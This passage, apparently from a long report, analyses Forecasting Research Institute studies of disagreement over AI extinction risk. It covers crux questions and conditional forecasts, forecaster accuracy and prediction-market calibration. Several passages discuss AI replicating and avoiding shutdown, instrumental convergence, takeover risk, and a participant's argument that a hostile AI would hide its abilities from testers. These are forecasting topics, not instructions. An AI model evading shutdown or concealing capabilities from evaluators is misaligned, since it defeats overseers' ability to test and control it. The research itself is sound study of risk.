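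That number means little by itself, so FRI compares it with the value of knowing for certain whether the catastrophe will happen. For someone at 20%, certain knowledge is worth −(0.2 log 0.2 + 0.8 log 0.8), or 0.217, and the crux is worth 2.08% of that. A crux that would move someone up by eight points or down by four therefore scores only about 2%, which Rosenberg and colleagues consider relatively good.

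They chose a logarithmic measure because they think a move from 0.1% to 0.2% often matters more than one from 15% to 18%, and many participants were at the low end of the scale. The formula still gives the move from 15% to 18% about nine times as much weight, though a simple count of percentage points would give it 30 times as much. Skeptics' VOI figures therefore look tiny. Even learning the answer for certain is worth only 0.0034 to someone at 0.1%, about a seventieth of its value to someone at 25%, so the percentages are easier to compare than the raw scores.

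### Value of discrimination

For two people, FRI measures a crux by its value of discrimination (VOD), which is their current disagreement minus the average disagreement they should expect once they know the answer. VOD is positive if the answer should narrow their disagreement (a convergent crux) and negative if it should widen it (a divergent crux). If their forecasts are a and b, their disagreement is D(a, b) + D(b, a). Since they may not agree on how likely the crux is, FRI weights the two answers by a compromise probability derived from the geometric mean of their odds.

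Rosenberg and colleagues illustrate a nearly perfect convergent crux with Alice, who puts the risk of extinction at 1%, and Bob, who puts it at 40%. Both would put the risk at 90% if AI caused explosive economic growth by 2030. Without that growth, Alice would put it at about 0.1% and Bob at about 0.7%. Alice gives the growth a 1% chance and Bob gives it 44%.

Alice and Bob's disagreement is now 0.710, and it would fall to zero if the growth happened and to about 0.005 if it didn't. The compromise probability of growth is about 8%, so the average disagreement afterwards is 0.92 × 0.005, or just under 0.005. The VOD is therefore about 0.705, which is 99.3% of their initial disagreement. Almost all of that disagreement comes from their different expectations about economic growth, and by 2030 they would know who was right about it.

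### What the participants' cruxes were worth

If the skeptics and the concerned group had been like Alice and Bob, they could have stopped arguing and waited until 2030. The table gives both groups' median answers for some of the cruxes. The medians within a row don't have to fit the formula for n, because each may come from a different person.

| Crux, by 2030 | Chance: concerned | Chance: skeptics | Concerned forecast if yes / if no | Skeptics' forecast if yes / if no |
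|---|---|---|---|---|
| METR or a similar group finds that AI can replicate, gain resources and avoid shutdown | 25% | 1% | 25% / 22.8% | 1% / 0.1% |
| Three of five named alignment researchers halve their risk estimates | 20% | 3% | 6% / 32.4% | 0.1% / 0.1% |
| The median superforecaster puts the risk at 5% or more | 30% | 5% | 28% / 16.7% | 1% / 0.02% |
| Two major powers are officially at war for a year | 11.5% | 2% | 40% / 18.9% | 0.2% / 0.12% |
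| Experts agree on a solution in principle to AI alignment | 5% | 5% | 2% / 23.8% | 0.1% / 0.1% |
| US growth averages at least 4% a year from 2023 | 25% | 10% | 25% / 25% | 0.1% / 0.1% |

The best convergent crux was the question about METR, an organisation that tests AI systems for dangerous abilities and was called ARC Evals in 2023. The 11 people on each side formed 121 possible pairs of opponents, and for 49 of those pairs this question was expected to narrow the gap more than any other. The runner-up, on whether an AI would write and deploy better AI-writing software without being asked, ranked first for only seven pairs.

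Even the METR crux was expected to narrow the median pair's disagreement only slightly. Blake, a skeptic, put the risk at 0.2%, and Yael, from the concerned group, put it at 22.9%, a gap of 22.7 percentage points. If METR found the abilities, Blake would hardly move and Yael would rise to 30.5%, widening the gap to about 30 points. If it didn't, Yael would fall to 19.4% and the gap would shrink to about 19. Blake gave the finding a 15% chance and Yael gave it 31.5%, for a compromise probability of 22.17%.

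On FRI's measure, the two sides' disagreement should shrink by 5.35%. Rosenberg and colleagues subtract 5.35% from the current gap of 22.7 points and report an expected gap of 21.48 points. But FRI's measure is logarithmic, so the percentage doesn't apply directly to the gap in points. Averaging the two possible gaps gives about 21.7 points. By either calculation, the best crux that 22 people found in eight weeks is expected to narrow the gap by only about one point.

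Most of the expected narrowing on this crux would also come from the concerned group, which would become slightly less worried if METR found nothing. The skeptics would become about ten times more worried if METR did find the abilities, but they gave that only a 1% chance.

### Only a disputed crux can bring people together

If Yael is right that the finding has a 31.5% chance, Yael's forecast after the crux should average 22.9%, because FRI calculated the forecast for a negative answer to produce that average. The expected gap would then stay at 22.7 points. If Blake's 15% is right, the expected gap falls to about 20.9 points. All of the expected narrowing therefore comes from treating the finding as less likely than Yael does.

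The same holds for any two people who agree on how likely a crux is. Each person's forecasts after the crux resolves must average out to their present one, so the expected gap between them can stay the same or grow but can't shrink, both in percentage points and on FRI's measure. A convergent crux therefore has to be something whose likelihood the two people already disagree about. The METR question qualified because the groups' medians were 25% and 1%. The expected reduction in disagreement was largest for pairs who were furthest apart on the question, such as Riley, who gave the finding a 55% chance, and Flint, who gave it 1%. For them, the expected reduction was 23%.

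Whether a disputed crux brings people together or drives them apart depends mostly on whether it would be good or bad news. If the concerned participant expects bad news that the skeptic doesn't, they move closer when it fails to arrive, but if the concerned participant hopes for good news that the skeptic thinks unlikely, they move further apart when it doesn't come. The most divergent crux, which was of the second kind, was whether at least three of five alignment researchers (Paul Christiano, Nate Soares, Neel Nanda, Richard Ngo and Rohin Shah) would say by 2030 that they had halved their estimates of the risk. The estimate of Riley, the concerned participant, would fall from 30% to 15% if they did and rise to 33.8% if they didn't, while the skeptic, Claire, would stay at one in a billion regardless. On FRI's measure, the pair should expect to disagree roughly 10% more once the answer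 is known.

Rosenberg and colleagues take this result as a sign that the groups don't trust each other's authorities. Claire's indifference does suggest this distrust, but it isn't what makes the crux divergent. If Claire had agreed with Riley that the chance was 20%, the expected gap would have stayed at 30 points.

### The two groups wanted different evidence

Both groups' top cruxes included changes of mind among people like themselves, but the rest didn't overlap. The concerned group's other cruxes were mostly about alignment. The skeptics' were about lethal technology and AI trying to gain power, such as by influencing an election on its own initiative. That fits the skeptics' doubts about whether AI could kill everyone and about arguments that rest on theory alone.

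Questions about peers' views ranked high for both sides. Among crux questions with a 2030 deadline, the one with the highest value of information for the skeptics was whether the median superforecaster's estimate had reached 5%. For the concerned group, it was the question about the five alignment researchers. Rosenberg and colleagues think participants assumed that if people they trust had changed their minds, new evidence must have come out. They doubt that participants were merely deferring to their peers.

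That's a sensible reason to update but an unhelpful crux, because it doesn't specify what the new evidence would be. It only replaces the question of what would change one person's mind with the question of what would change somebody else's. For the skeptics, the second question is partly about themselves, because FRI planned to ask the superforecasters from the 2022 tournament, who included most of the skeptics.

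Some popular subjects of debate turned out to be nearly useless as cruxes. The question of whether US growth would average 4% had no value to the median participant in either group. Participants pointed out that the US had managed 4% in the late 1990s, and many couldn't see what growth had to do with extinction. The questions of whether the government would require tests of AI systems before release and whether AI would become a partisan issue also scored zero. These subjects may be important, but they don't explain why campaigners on either side differ in their estimates of extinction.

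A crux can also score zero for the median participant because it shifts people's estimates strongly in different directions, or because the question is badly worded. Both groups thought it mattered whether AI systems with quite different aims would all come to seek resources and resist shutdown, which researchers call instrumental convergence. But a crux about four published demonstrations of this tendency scored zero, partly because participants thought such demonstrations would be easy to produce.

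People disagreed about what the answer to the question about 15% growth by 2070 would mean. The question was worth more to the concerned group than any other crux, at 8.93% of the maximum. Yet across both groups, ten people would have become more worried if such growth occurred, eight less worried, and four neither. Vincent's estimate would have been 60% with the growth and 13.9% without it, because Vincent thought AI capable of transforming the economy has a lot in common with AI capable of ending the world. Stella's would have been 1% with it and 19.8% without it. The question excluded production by AI that humans didn't control, so Stella reasoned that a yes would mean people had learned to control very powerful systems.

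### Why so little of the gap could close

Part of the reason is arithmetic. A skeptic who thought they were likely to become much more worried would already need a higher estimate. Someone at 0.1% can give at most a 10% chance of later being at 1%, since that possibility alone accounts for the full 0.1%. By the same rule, they can give at most a 0.5% chance of reaching 20%, the concerned group's final median.

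On a call during the study, one skeptic guessed that there was a 50% chance that events in the next seven years would change their forecast, almost certainly upwards. They then realised that their current forecast must be too low, and raised it tenfold.

The arithmetic restricts the concerned group much less. Someone who puts the risk at 25% could consistently expect a 75% chance that their estimate will fall almost to zero by 2030. They would only need to believe that it will be clear by then whether AI is going to destroy humanity. The concerned participants evidently didn't believe that, which is unsurprising because the catastrophe could come at any time in the following 70 years.

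Better cruxes may also exist that nobody thought of, and Rosenberg and colleagues invite readers to propose some. There seems to be room for improvement, because participants differed so much in what would move them. When FRI took each participant's own best crux instead of one crux for the whole group, the median score was 5.29% of the maximum for the concerned group and 9.53% for the skeptics. These figures are probably a little too high, since picking the highest of more than 30 quick guesses also selects some that are high by mistake.

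FRI asked about one crux at a time, but some events may matter mainly in combination. Suppose someone thinks catastrophe has a 20% chance if AI can copy itself freely and governments fail to respond, and a 1% chance otherwise. If they give each condition an independent 10% chance, their overall forecast is about 1.2%. Learning only that AI can copy itself would raise it to 2.9%, and learning that both conditions hold would raise it to 20%. A study that asked about each event separately would miss most of that increase. The limit on expected changes also applies to combinations of events, so someone at 0.1% still has at most a 10% chance of reaching 1%.

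### Who decides whether a crux has happened

A crux settles a disagreement only if both sides accept the answer. The METR question required AI to be able to avoid deactivation "in the wild". That could mean renting servers from several companies, so that a new copy starts whenever someone shuts one down. It could also mean breaking into a guarded computing centre and staying there, which would be much harder. A participant who pictures the rented servers will give the crux a higher probability, and find it less alarming, than one who pictures the break-in.

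Some skeptics who gave the crux a fairly high probability expected AI to pass in an "underwhelming way", as Ash put it. Eve thought safety organisations had powerful incentives to conclude that AI had technically passed. Source bias therefore returns when the crux is resolved. If METR announces in 2029 that AI can replicate and evade shutdown, a skeptic may treat the announcement as one more partisan estimate.

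FRI handled the problem better on some questions than on others. A panel with equal numbers of nominees from each side would settle disputes over the question on US AI regulation, but the concerned team would choose all the experts for the question on an alignment solution. This may be why the skeptics ignored the alignment crux, though they might have ignored it anyway.

Even a clear answer doesn't always show what caused what. Suppose Congress passes strict AI laws by 2030. The laws might reduce the risk, but Congress may have passed them because AI had become frightening. FRI asked for a forecast "conditional on" the event, which participants could read as asking about the effect of the event alone or about everything its occurrence would reveal about the world. Rosenberg and colleagues think most participants read it the second way. Someone who would be more worried after the laws passed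 may still support them, so it is a mistake to quote these forecasts as evidence about which policies work.

The METR crux had the same ambiguity. A positive finding would mean that AI had become more dangerous, but also that people were testing it well enough to notice. Such a finding would have lowered Ume's estimate from 60% to 3%. Ume argued that a hostile AI with these abilities would have little reason to reveal them to its testers, so a system that revealed them was probably on our side.

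Many of these answers may not have been stable. FRI asked twice about "escalating warning shots", meaning an AI disaster that kills 10,000 people or does $1 billion of damage, followed within three years by one ten times worse. In the ten-minute version, the concerned group's median forecast after such disasters was 37%. In the one-hour version it was 17%, below the group's starting point. Individual answers ranged from 6% to 90%. After an hour's thought, the group found one of the most alarming events on the list mildly reassuring, perhaps because it would lead people to act.

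*Roots of Disagreement on AI Risk* also tests whether the rankings were due to chance. FRI drew many random samples from its participants and ranked the cruxes again for each sample. The top few mostly stayed near the top, but the order of the rest was largely random.

The essay *All forecasting is conditional forecasting* raises a more basic objection to comparing people by asking them many conditional questions about one final outcome. People often disagree because they think in different basic terms. A skeptic who thinks in terms of institutions and a safety researcher who thinks in terms of an AI's goals can both answer a question about METR, but perhaps neither would have chosen to ask it.

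### Conditional Trees

FRI's other project on cruxes addressed the worry that good questions might exist but nobody had found them. *Conditional Trees* (McCaslin, Rosenberg and colleagues, 2024) reports that FRI interviewed 21 experts on AI and existential risk and three superforecasters between May 2022 and October 2023. FRI asked each of them for the probability that AI would cause human extinction by 2100, and then for events that would substantially change that probability. Each event had to be at least 10% likely, though sometimes only if an earlier event had happened. Together, the events form a tree in which each branch leads to a different final probability of extinction.

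The staff wrote 75 questions based on the interviews, and eight superforecasters judged how much the answers would change their minds. FRI then compared 13 of these questions with the ten AI questions that had attracted the most forecasters on two public forecasting platforms. Nine of the 13 scored higher on value of information (VOI) than all ten popular questions. Among questions due to resolve by 2030, those from the interviews were on average nine times as informative as the popular ones (p = 0.025).

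The best question was whether AI would cause large-scale deaths by 2050 and the response would be ineffective. It had 6.34% of the value of certain knowledge. The figure was 3.55% for a question about AI systems depriving people of basic rights by 2030, for instance by freezing the assets of 1% of a country's population for over a year. It was only 0.28% for the best of the popular questions, which was about success in aligning AI more capable than people.

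The comparison is less impressive than it sounds, because nobody had designed the popular questions to predict extinction. People forecast on public platforms for many reasons, including fun. Still, questions about concrete harm from AI made up 20% of the interview set and 7% of the platform set, which suggests that public forecasting had neglected what worried the experts.

There were only eight judges, all relatively unworried about AI, while the experts who rated questions were all highly worried. McCaslin and colleagues therefore can't tell whether the two groups wanted different evidence because of their expertise or their opinions. The differences did resemble those in the 2023 study. Superforecasters gave the most weight to concrete harm, while experts also cared about alignment and advanced abilities.

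The method also took a lot of work, including more than 20 long interviews and 75 questions to write. McCaslin and colleagues suggest reducing it through shorter interviews, crowdsourcing or help from language models. In August 2024 FRI opened the main question and four of the best indicators to the public in Metaculus' *Conditional Trees* (2024), a series where people can also forecast extinction given each indicator. The series is due to close in July 2100.

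### The cruxes in December 2026

By December 2026, AI had clearly met one of the 2023 cruxes. FRI had asked whether an AI system would be responsible by 2030 for solving the Collatz conjecture, one of the unsolved problems on David Hilbert's list from 1900, or one of the unsolved Millennium Prize problems. The Riemann hypothesis is on both lists. Levent Alpöge, a mathematician at Anthropic, proved it with the company's model Claude, as Understanding AI (November 2026) reported in *An Anthropic mathematician just solved math's most famous problem*. The skeptics, though less worried about AI, had given the crux a 20% chance, compared with the concerned group's 10%. One question is weak evidence of who forecasts better in general, and *Assessing Near-Term Accuracy in the Existential Risk Persuasion Tournament* found that superforecasters and experts performed about equally overall on 38 questions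 from the 2022 tournament.

The participants' conditional forecasts imply that the proof should hardly change their estimates. The concerned group's median forecast was 20% if AI solved such a problem and 23.75% if it didn't, and the skeptics' medians were 0.12% and 0.1%. But participants gave these answers in ten minutes, and most people on both sides thought the event unlikely, which made it easy to say that it wouldn't sway them.

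Other cruxes are close to resolving, or would be if their wording were clearer. The skeptics gave a 70% chance, and the concerned group 65%, that AI would reliably write more than 10,000 lines of bug-free code. In *Rewriting Bun in Rust*, Jarred Sumner (July 2026) describes moving a program of about 535,000 lines to another programming language in 11 days, with one engineer supervising Claude. AI can clearly write enough code to meet the threshold, but the two sides could still disagree about whether it does so "reliably" and whether the code is "bug-free".

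The METR crux is harder to judge from recent tests. The UK AI Security Institute (December 2026), in *GPT-6 Astra and GPT-6.2 Astra solve Zero Energy, our hardest cyber range to date*, reports that two OpenAI models broke into its hardest simulated company network in every completed run. That skill would help an AI that was trying to copy itself. But nobody was defending the network, and breaking in doesn't show that a model could replicate or survive an attempt to shut it down, so the result alone doesn't meet the crux.

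The answer to the crux about alignment researchers may turn out to be no. *Sock puppets* (Forbes Australia, November 2026) reports that Christiano, one of the five, told an audience that month that there was a high risk of an AI takeover within three years. But a takeover needn't be an existential catastrophe as FRI defined it, and three of the other four could still halve their estimates. If the answer is no, the concerned group's conditional forecasts imply that its members should become more worried by 2030, while the skeptics should barely change their estimates.

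The 2023 study contains one small test of whether people change their minds in the way they say they will. The concerned group expected policy to make little difference. Their median forecast was 20% if the United States adopted at least four of 12 proposals by Luke Muehlhauser, of Open Philanthropy, and 22.9% if it didn't. But three of them lowered their forecasts during the study, one by half, citing the political and public response to AI. Rosenberg and colleagues call this apparently inconsistent. A participant who halves a forecast over the public mood probably hadn't foreseen how much politics would matter to them, even if a change in that mood is different from a list of American regulations.

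McCaslin and colleagues propose checking, as questions begin to resolve in 2030, whether forecasters update as they had expected to. FRI could check the mathematics crux now, since it has the participants' conditional forecasts from 2023. It could ask the same 22 people what their forecasts are today and whether the proof contributed to any change.

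## What the resolved questions show about whose forecasts to trust

Most of the 2023 cruxes won't have answers until 2030, but some questions from the 2022 tournament already do. If the people who forecast the next few years best also tended to share one view of the risk by 2100, observers would have a reason to prefer that view, whatever interests or friendships had influenced it. One contributor to *Tetlock on low AI xrisk*, a discussion on the Effective Altruism Forum, thought there was already enough evidence for everyone to revise their views, because Tetlock's earlier research had found superforecasters significantly better at prediction than domain experts.

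That research was mostly about politics and economics. It would settle the argument about AI only if superforecasters also predicted AI more accurately than experts do, and if skill at predicting a test score three years ahead carried over to predicting extinction.

### The first 38 answers

By mid-2025, 38 of the tournament's 172 questions had resolved. They covered AI benchmarks, renewable energy, carbon capture, bioweapons and nuclear weapons. In September 2025 the Forecasting Research Institute reported that superforecasters and experts answering questions in their own field were almost equally accurate. The most and least accurate groups were 0.18 standard deviations apart, roughly the difference between ranking 50th and 43rd out of 100, and chance could explain the gap.

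The test was sensitive enough to detect differences in skill. A comparison group of educated members of the public scored 1.82 standard deviations below the median participant, around the third percentile. Both groups in the tournament clearly knew something the public didn't, but neither had an overall advantage over the other.

Individual forecasters failed to beat either a rule that predicted no change or one that extended the current trend. Taking the median of everyone's forecasts improved accuracy by about one standard deviation, which was perhaps enough to beat the no-change rule but not the trend rule. Prediction markets, where people bet on events, also did worse than simple methods at forecasting infectious disease, according to *Prediction Markets Underperform Simple Baselines For Infectious Disease Forecasting* (Dudley and Magdaleno, 2026).

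Extending trends works well for other questions, but titotal explains in *Eight reasons that existential risk estimates are so uncertain* why it fails for extinction. AI has caused too few deaths to give a good trendline. Drawing one anyway would probably give a very low probability of extinction, but that estimate would describe today's AI rather than the future technology that people worry about.

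FRI also compared participants' accuracy on the resolved questions with their estimates of long-term risk. The correlations were all close to zero, and none was statistically significant. In 2022, the participants who were best at predicting other people's forecasts had given lower estimates of extinction risk, which seemed to favour the lower estimates. Since accuracy about actual events shows no such pattern, it is more likely than it seemed then that the 2022 result came from knowing what superforecasters tend to think.

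A weak link could still exist. About 110 people stayed until the end of the tournament, and if FRI's analysis covered roughly that many, it could easily have missed a true correlation of up to about 0.2 in either direction. Scores on 38 questions are also a noisy measure of skill. If luck accounted for three quarters of the variation in scores, a true correlation of 0.4 would show up as only 0.2. FRI concludes that short-run accuracy so far provides limited evidence about whose long-term estimates are most credible.

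### Opposite errors on AI and green technology

The two groups tied overall, but there were large differences between subjects. Both underestimated AI progress, superforecasters by more. The table gives the probabilities they assigned to results that AI systems later achieved.

| Outcome | Superforecasters | Experts |
|---|---|---|
| Score on MATH (competition problems) | 9.3% | 21.4% |
| Score on MMLU (exam questions in many subjects) | 7.2% | 25% |
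| Score on QuALITY (understanding long texts) | 20.1% | 43.5% |
| Gold-medal performance at the International Mathematical Olympiad by 2025 | 2.3% | 8.6% |
| Average | 9.7% | 24.6% |

How strongly these results favour the experts depends on whether the four outcomes were independent. If they were, the likelihood ratios would multiply to about 65 to 1 in the experts' favour. But all four depended on how fast AI models would improve, and a forecaster who misjudged that would probably be wrong on all of them. Treating them as a single question, with the average probabilities, gives a ratio of only about 2.5 to 1. The right ratio is somewhere in between, probably nearer the lower figure.

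Both groups were too optimistic about green technology, the experts more so than the superforecasters. Hydrogen made with renewable electricity cost $7.50 a kilogram in 2024, but the superforecasters' median forecast had been $4.50 and the experts' $3.50. Machines that remove carbon dioxide directly from the air captured 10,000 tonnes that year. The superforecasters had expected 320,000 tonnes and the experts 600,000.

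In both fields, the experts expected faster change than the superforecasters did. They were more accurate than the superforecasters about AI but less accurate about hydrogen and carbon capture. This may be because people who believe in a technology are more likely to specialise in it, and only some technologies live up to their hopes, but two fields are too few to establish this. Still, always trusting either group would have been a mistake in one of the fields. If the tournament had included more AI questions, the experts might have been more accurate overall.

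### AI forecasts since 2025

Superforecasters continued to underestimate AI progress after those questions resolved. Todd (2026), in *Recent AI progress wasn’t overhyped. Almost everyone underestimated it*, compared 18 months of forecasts with events and found that superforecasters and the general public had underestimated progress most. AI experts also underestimated it, but by less. For the most part, only the leaders of AI companies overestimated it, and Todd thinks anyone who read their "six months" as six to 18 months would have done fairly well.

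Some forecasts were much too low. In August 2025 Todd joined an FRI forecasting panel and predicted that AI would score 32% on FrontierMath, a set of very hard mathematics problems, by the end of 2026. His forecast was higher than most, but AI reached 40% by the end of 2025 and 94% by September 2026. Superforecasters expected OpenAI and Anthropic to have combined annualised revenue of $90 billion by the end of 2026, but the companies had reached $100 billion by July. On METR's measure of how long a task AI can complete with 80% reliability, most forecasters expected AI to reach three hours by the end of 2026, and it did so in April.

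These results count against discounting a forecast because the forecaster has a stake in the answer. Company leaders gain more than almost anyone from the belief that AI is advancing quickly, yet their forecasts were more accurate than those of people with no obvious interest. However, they also see models before the public does and decide how much to spend on the next ones, which could explain their accuracy even if they have no general skill at forecasting. Todd also scored them on how fast AI would progress, not how dangerous it would be.

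Todd isn't neutral either. In March 2025, Todd argued that artificial general intelligence had a significant chance of arriving by 2030, and a finding that AI is progressing faster than forecast supports that argument. Todd also chose which forecasts to compare. But most of the figures are easy to check, and in the article Todd openly acknowledges making mistakes, the worst of which concerned mathematics.

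In 2000 the Clay Mathematics Institute offered $1 million each for solutions to seven math problems, the Millennium Prize problems. Todd reports that in a December 2024 survey of over 1,000 AI researchers, the median estimate for when AI would solve an unsolved problem of this kind was about 2054. Todd had given AI a 7% chance of doing so by December 2027. *The AI Forecasting Agenda* (Alexander 2026) reports that in summer 2026, top human and AI forecasters put the chance that AI would solve one that year at 5%. In September, OpenAI's AI solved the Navier–Stokes problem, which concerns the equations of fluid flow. In November, Alpöge used Claude to prove the Riemann hypothesis, another of the seven, as Understanding AI reported.

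The 2026 forecasters already expected a much shorter wait than the researchers surveyed in 2024. If the chance stayed constant, 5% in half a year would mean a median wait of about seven years instead of nearly 30. Even for a well-calibrated forecaster, a 5% event should happen one time in 20, so the Navier–Stokes result alone wouldn't be strong evidence against the forecasters. The pattern of repeated misses in the same direction looks worse. Alexander calls AI a "forecasting anomaly", a field where techniques that work elsewhere seem to fail, though some experts deny that there is a problem.

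Todd's explanation is that AI began to improve faster in 2024, and in early 2025 it was unclear whether that would last. Many of Todd's forecasts fell halfway between the old and new trends, but AI kept to the new one. A single wrong guess about the trend could produce many misses, so Todd's misses are weaker evidence of bad judgment than their number suggests.

### A million forecasts on other subjects

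In 2026 Dickerson, Shinitzky and colleagues published a test in *PNAS* that covered much more than AI questions (an earlier version was titled *The knowability of the future*). They checked 1,014,122 forecasts, spanning ten years and 12 subject areas, from the betting markets Polymarket and Kalshi, the play-money market Manifold and the forecasting site Metaculus. Tabarrok (2026), in *Prediction Markets Are Accurate*, quotes their main result, which is that events the platforms gave a p% probability happened about p% of the time.

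Forecasters call this property calibration. It held overall, but NEWSru.co.il's *Израильские ученые попробовали ответить на вопрос* (2026) reports that the platforms consistently overestimated the probability of events involving military conflict, international relations and technology, and underestimated the probability of those involving elections. Traders on Polymarket and Kalshi bet real money, so directly rewarding accuracy probably doesn't remove every shared error.

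Crowds expected too much of technology in the million forecasts, but too little of AI in the forecasts on Todd's list. Lowering every AI forecast to correct for the general pattern would have made the errors on that list worse. Perhaps many technology questions ask whether a company will do something new before a deadline, and companies are often late. An average error across a broad field is a poor guide to one unusual technology within it, and for the same reason, the errors on Todd's list don't justify raising all AI forecasts, including forecasts of catastrophe.

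Calibration is also easier to achieve than it sounds. Decker (2026), in *Do Prediction Markets Create Information?*, gives the example of a market that assigns every team in every match a 50% chance of winning. In a sport without draws it would be perfectly calibrated and completely useless. Decker prefers the Brier score, which splits into three parts:

Brier score = calibration error − resolution + uncertainty.

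Calibration error and resolution are computed by grouping forecasts with the same probability. Calibration error is the average squared gap between that probability and how often the group's events happened. Resolution is the average squared gap between each group's frequency and the overall frequency, so it is large when the forecaster separates likely events from unlikely ones. Uncertainty is o(1 − o), where o is the overall frequency, so it doesn't depend on the forecasts.

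The market that always gives 50% has no calibration error and no resolution, so its Brier score is 0.25. Decker compares it with a much more useful market, which gives one side a 100% chance in every match and is wrong in 1% of them. The second market's calibration error is slightly higher, at 0.01², or 0.0001, but its resolution is 0.49², or 0.2401. Its score is therefore 0.0001 − 0.2401 + 0.25, or 0.01.

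The real platforms did better than Decker's useless market. According to NEWSru.co.il, they were already well calibrated a quarter of the way through a contract's life, and accuracy improved as the event approached mainly because participants got better at distinguishing events that would happen from those that wouldn't. Forecasts of extinction by 2100 will be in the first quarter of their life until about 2040. Good calibration at that stage may reflect little more than knowing how often events of a given kind occur, and nobody knows that for AI catastrophe.

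### From faster progress to greater danger

These misses are some evidence that superforecasters also underestimate extinction risk, but they don't establish it. Superforecasters looked like the neutral party in this dispute, yet they did worse than the experts on the questions that have resolved. The skeptics in the 2023 study, most of them superforecasters, also tended to defend their low risk estimates on the grounds that the world usually changes slowly. If that expectation produced both the low risk estimates and the bad forecasts of AI progress, the bad forecasts should reduce confidence in the risk estimates.

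But proving theorems sooner than expected doesn't make an AI more dangerous. The probability of an AI catastrophe is roughly the probability that very powerful AI arrives, multiplied by the probability that it then causes a catastrophe. Nearly all the evidence from benchmarks, revenue and mathematics concerns the first probability, while the two sides disagree mainly about the second. When FRI asked superforecasters to assume that artificial general intelligence would arrive by 2070, their median estimate of extinction risk rose to only 1%. A superforecaster could therefore accept every correction in Todd's article and still be far less worried than the experts.

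Even a listener who assumed that being right about benchmarks is a perfect sign of being right about extinction wouldn't have to change their estimate much. Suppose they began by giving equal weight to the superforecasters' 0.38% and the experts' 3%, for an average of 1.7%. A likelihood ratio of 2.5 from the four AI questions would raise the weight on the experts to about 72% and the listener's estimate to 2.3%. A ratio of 65 would raise the estimate to almost 3%. FRI's near-zero correlations don't support the listener's assumption.

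There is a little evidence so far about the effects of AI progress, and it favors the skeptics more. Todd notes that most forecasters expected no large effects on GDP or employment by now, and there have been none. But Todd shared that view, so its success doesn't show whether people who are worried about AI forecast better or worse than people who aren't. Large effects could also still come later.

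### Can anyone check a probability of extinction?

Narayanan and Kapoor argue that more resolved questions of this kind wouldn't help. In *AI existential risk probabilities are too unreliable to inform policy*, they imagine a forecaster with an excellent record on elections who announces, without giving evidence, that aliens will land within a year. That record shouldn't make the prediction more credible, because elections and alien landings are too dissimilar for skill at forecasting one to carry over to the other. They argue that the same is true of extinction by AI.

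Narayanan and Kapoor also make a statistical objection. They imagine forecaster F, who reports the true probability of every event, and forecaster G, who does the same but never goes below 1%, even when the true probability is one in a million. They calculate that if the true probabilities range evenly from 0 to 1, it would take on the order of a hundred million forecasts to be 95% sure that F would get the better logarithmic score, and about a trillion for the Brier score. They conclude that nobody can detect a habit of overestimating rare risks.

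Those numbers are so large partly because F and G forecast different events, so most of the difference between their scores comes from who happened to get the easier questions. In a tournament, everyone can answer the same questions. F and G then tie on every event above 1%. On events below 1%, F's logarithmic score is better by 0.0025 on average, with a standard deviation of about 0.05, so one to two thousand such questions would be enough to detect the difference. No tournament on existential risk has asked nearly that many, but the platforms in the *PNAS* study have resolved about a million questions, which researchers could use to check whether particular forecasters exaggerate rare events in general.

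The argument about aliens is harder to answer. Someone could give reliable forecasts for a thousand unlikely events, such as bank failures and coups, and still have no insight into whether an AI would act against its developers.

Narayanan and Kapoor suspect that scoring also pushes estimates of rare risks upwards, because the logarithmic score heavily penalises giving almost no chance to something that happens. An uncertain forecaster would then choose the higher end of their range. But if a forecaster thinks the risk is equally likely to be 0.01% or 1%, their best report is the average, 0.505%, which is also the right figure for calculating the expected damage. This isn't an exaggeration, although it is higher than many people's intuitive "best guess", as noted in a footnote to the essay.

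Hickman (2024), in *A Case for Nuanced Risk Assessment*, replied that probabilities for such events are useful, including for policy. Hickman worked at Metaculus, as the post discloses, and had analysed data for the Forecasting Research Institute's account of the 2022 AI forecasts, so this defence also came from inside the field. Hickman argues partly that people who publish probabilities can be held to account, because others can track who is consistently right about AI progress. That is true, and Todd's article is a good example. But this argument doesn't answer the objection about aliens, because a good record of forecasting AI progress may not carry over to forecasting extinction.

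A more hostile reply, Doom Debates' *P(Doom) Estimates Shouldn't Inform Policy??* (2024), accused the essay of misunderstanding the basics of Bayesian epistemology. In that view, a probability is a degree of belief, so a person can have one for an unprecedented event. But Narayanan and Kapoor object to governments restricting people's freedom based on numbers that nobody can justify to those who doubt them. They say they don't object in principle to assigning probabilities to unprecedented events.

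The essay ends with the claim that restrictions on AI development are likely to *increase* existential risk. One reader made a better objection by asking how anyone can be confident of that if nobody can estimate the risk. Narayanan and Kapoor recommend policies that would help even if the risk is negligible. The reader agreed, but thought governments should also check that their policies would be good if the risk is high. This seems right, and it means that the unreliability of the estimates doesn't favour either side.

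Another reader doubted that an estimate of AI risk has a clear meaning. Forecasters can estimate the danger an asteroid would pose if nobody tried to deflect it. AI has no such baseline, because companies already try to make their systems controllable so that people will buy them. The same problem would make an estimate's accuracy hard to check later. If governments acted on a 10% estimate and no catastrophe followed, nobody could tell whether the estimate had been wrong or the policy had worked.

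Narayanan and Kapoor do accept forecasts of AI milestones, because forecasters can build up a record on them, but they worry about how the milestones are defined. In 2024 forecasters on Metaculus gave a 96% chance that machines would match human intelligence before 2040. Narayanan and Kapoor agreed, but only because the question defined intelligence by graduate exams. The 2022 tournament used a judge instead of a definition for one question, which was whether the philosopher Nick Bostrom would affirm by 2030 that artificial general intelligence exists. The superforecasters gave that a 1% chance and the experts 9%.

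## Expert panels and AI forecasters as sources outside the dispute

In the 2022 and 2023 studies, the two sides argued with each other, and few people changed their minds. Another way to deal with partisan estimates is to ask different forecasters. FRI has tried this twice since 2025, first with a panel of experts from several fields and then with AI models.

### Who is on the expert panel

The Longitudinal Expert AI Panel (LEAP) began in June 2025. FRI sends the panel a survey of five or six questions roughly once a month and plans to continue for at least three years. *The Longitudinal Expert AI Panel* (Murphy, Rosenberg and colleagues, 2025) covers the first three surveys, in which 339 experts took part: 76 computer scientists, 76 people working in the AI industry, 68 economists and 119 specialists in AI policy. Sixty superforecasters and about 1,400 members of the public answered the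 same questions.

FRI wanted people whom a government might consult, so it drew up lists of heavily cited AI researchers, leading economists, contributors to the largest AI models, and staff of policy institutes such as RAND and Brookings. Karger had regretted not recruiting the 2022 experts from a defined population like this. With a list, FRI can compare the people who answered with those who didn't.

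Of about 4,000 people on the expanded lists, 280 (7%) had completed a survey. The rate on the industry list was 3.5%. FRI also invited 172 people whom other invitees had recommended, a convenient way to find experts that can also bring in their friends. People with ties to effective altruism were 14% of the original invitees and 28% of the respondents, while staff of the leading AI labs were 18% of the invitees and 8% of the respondents.

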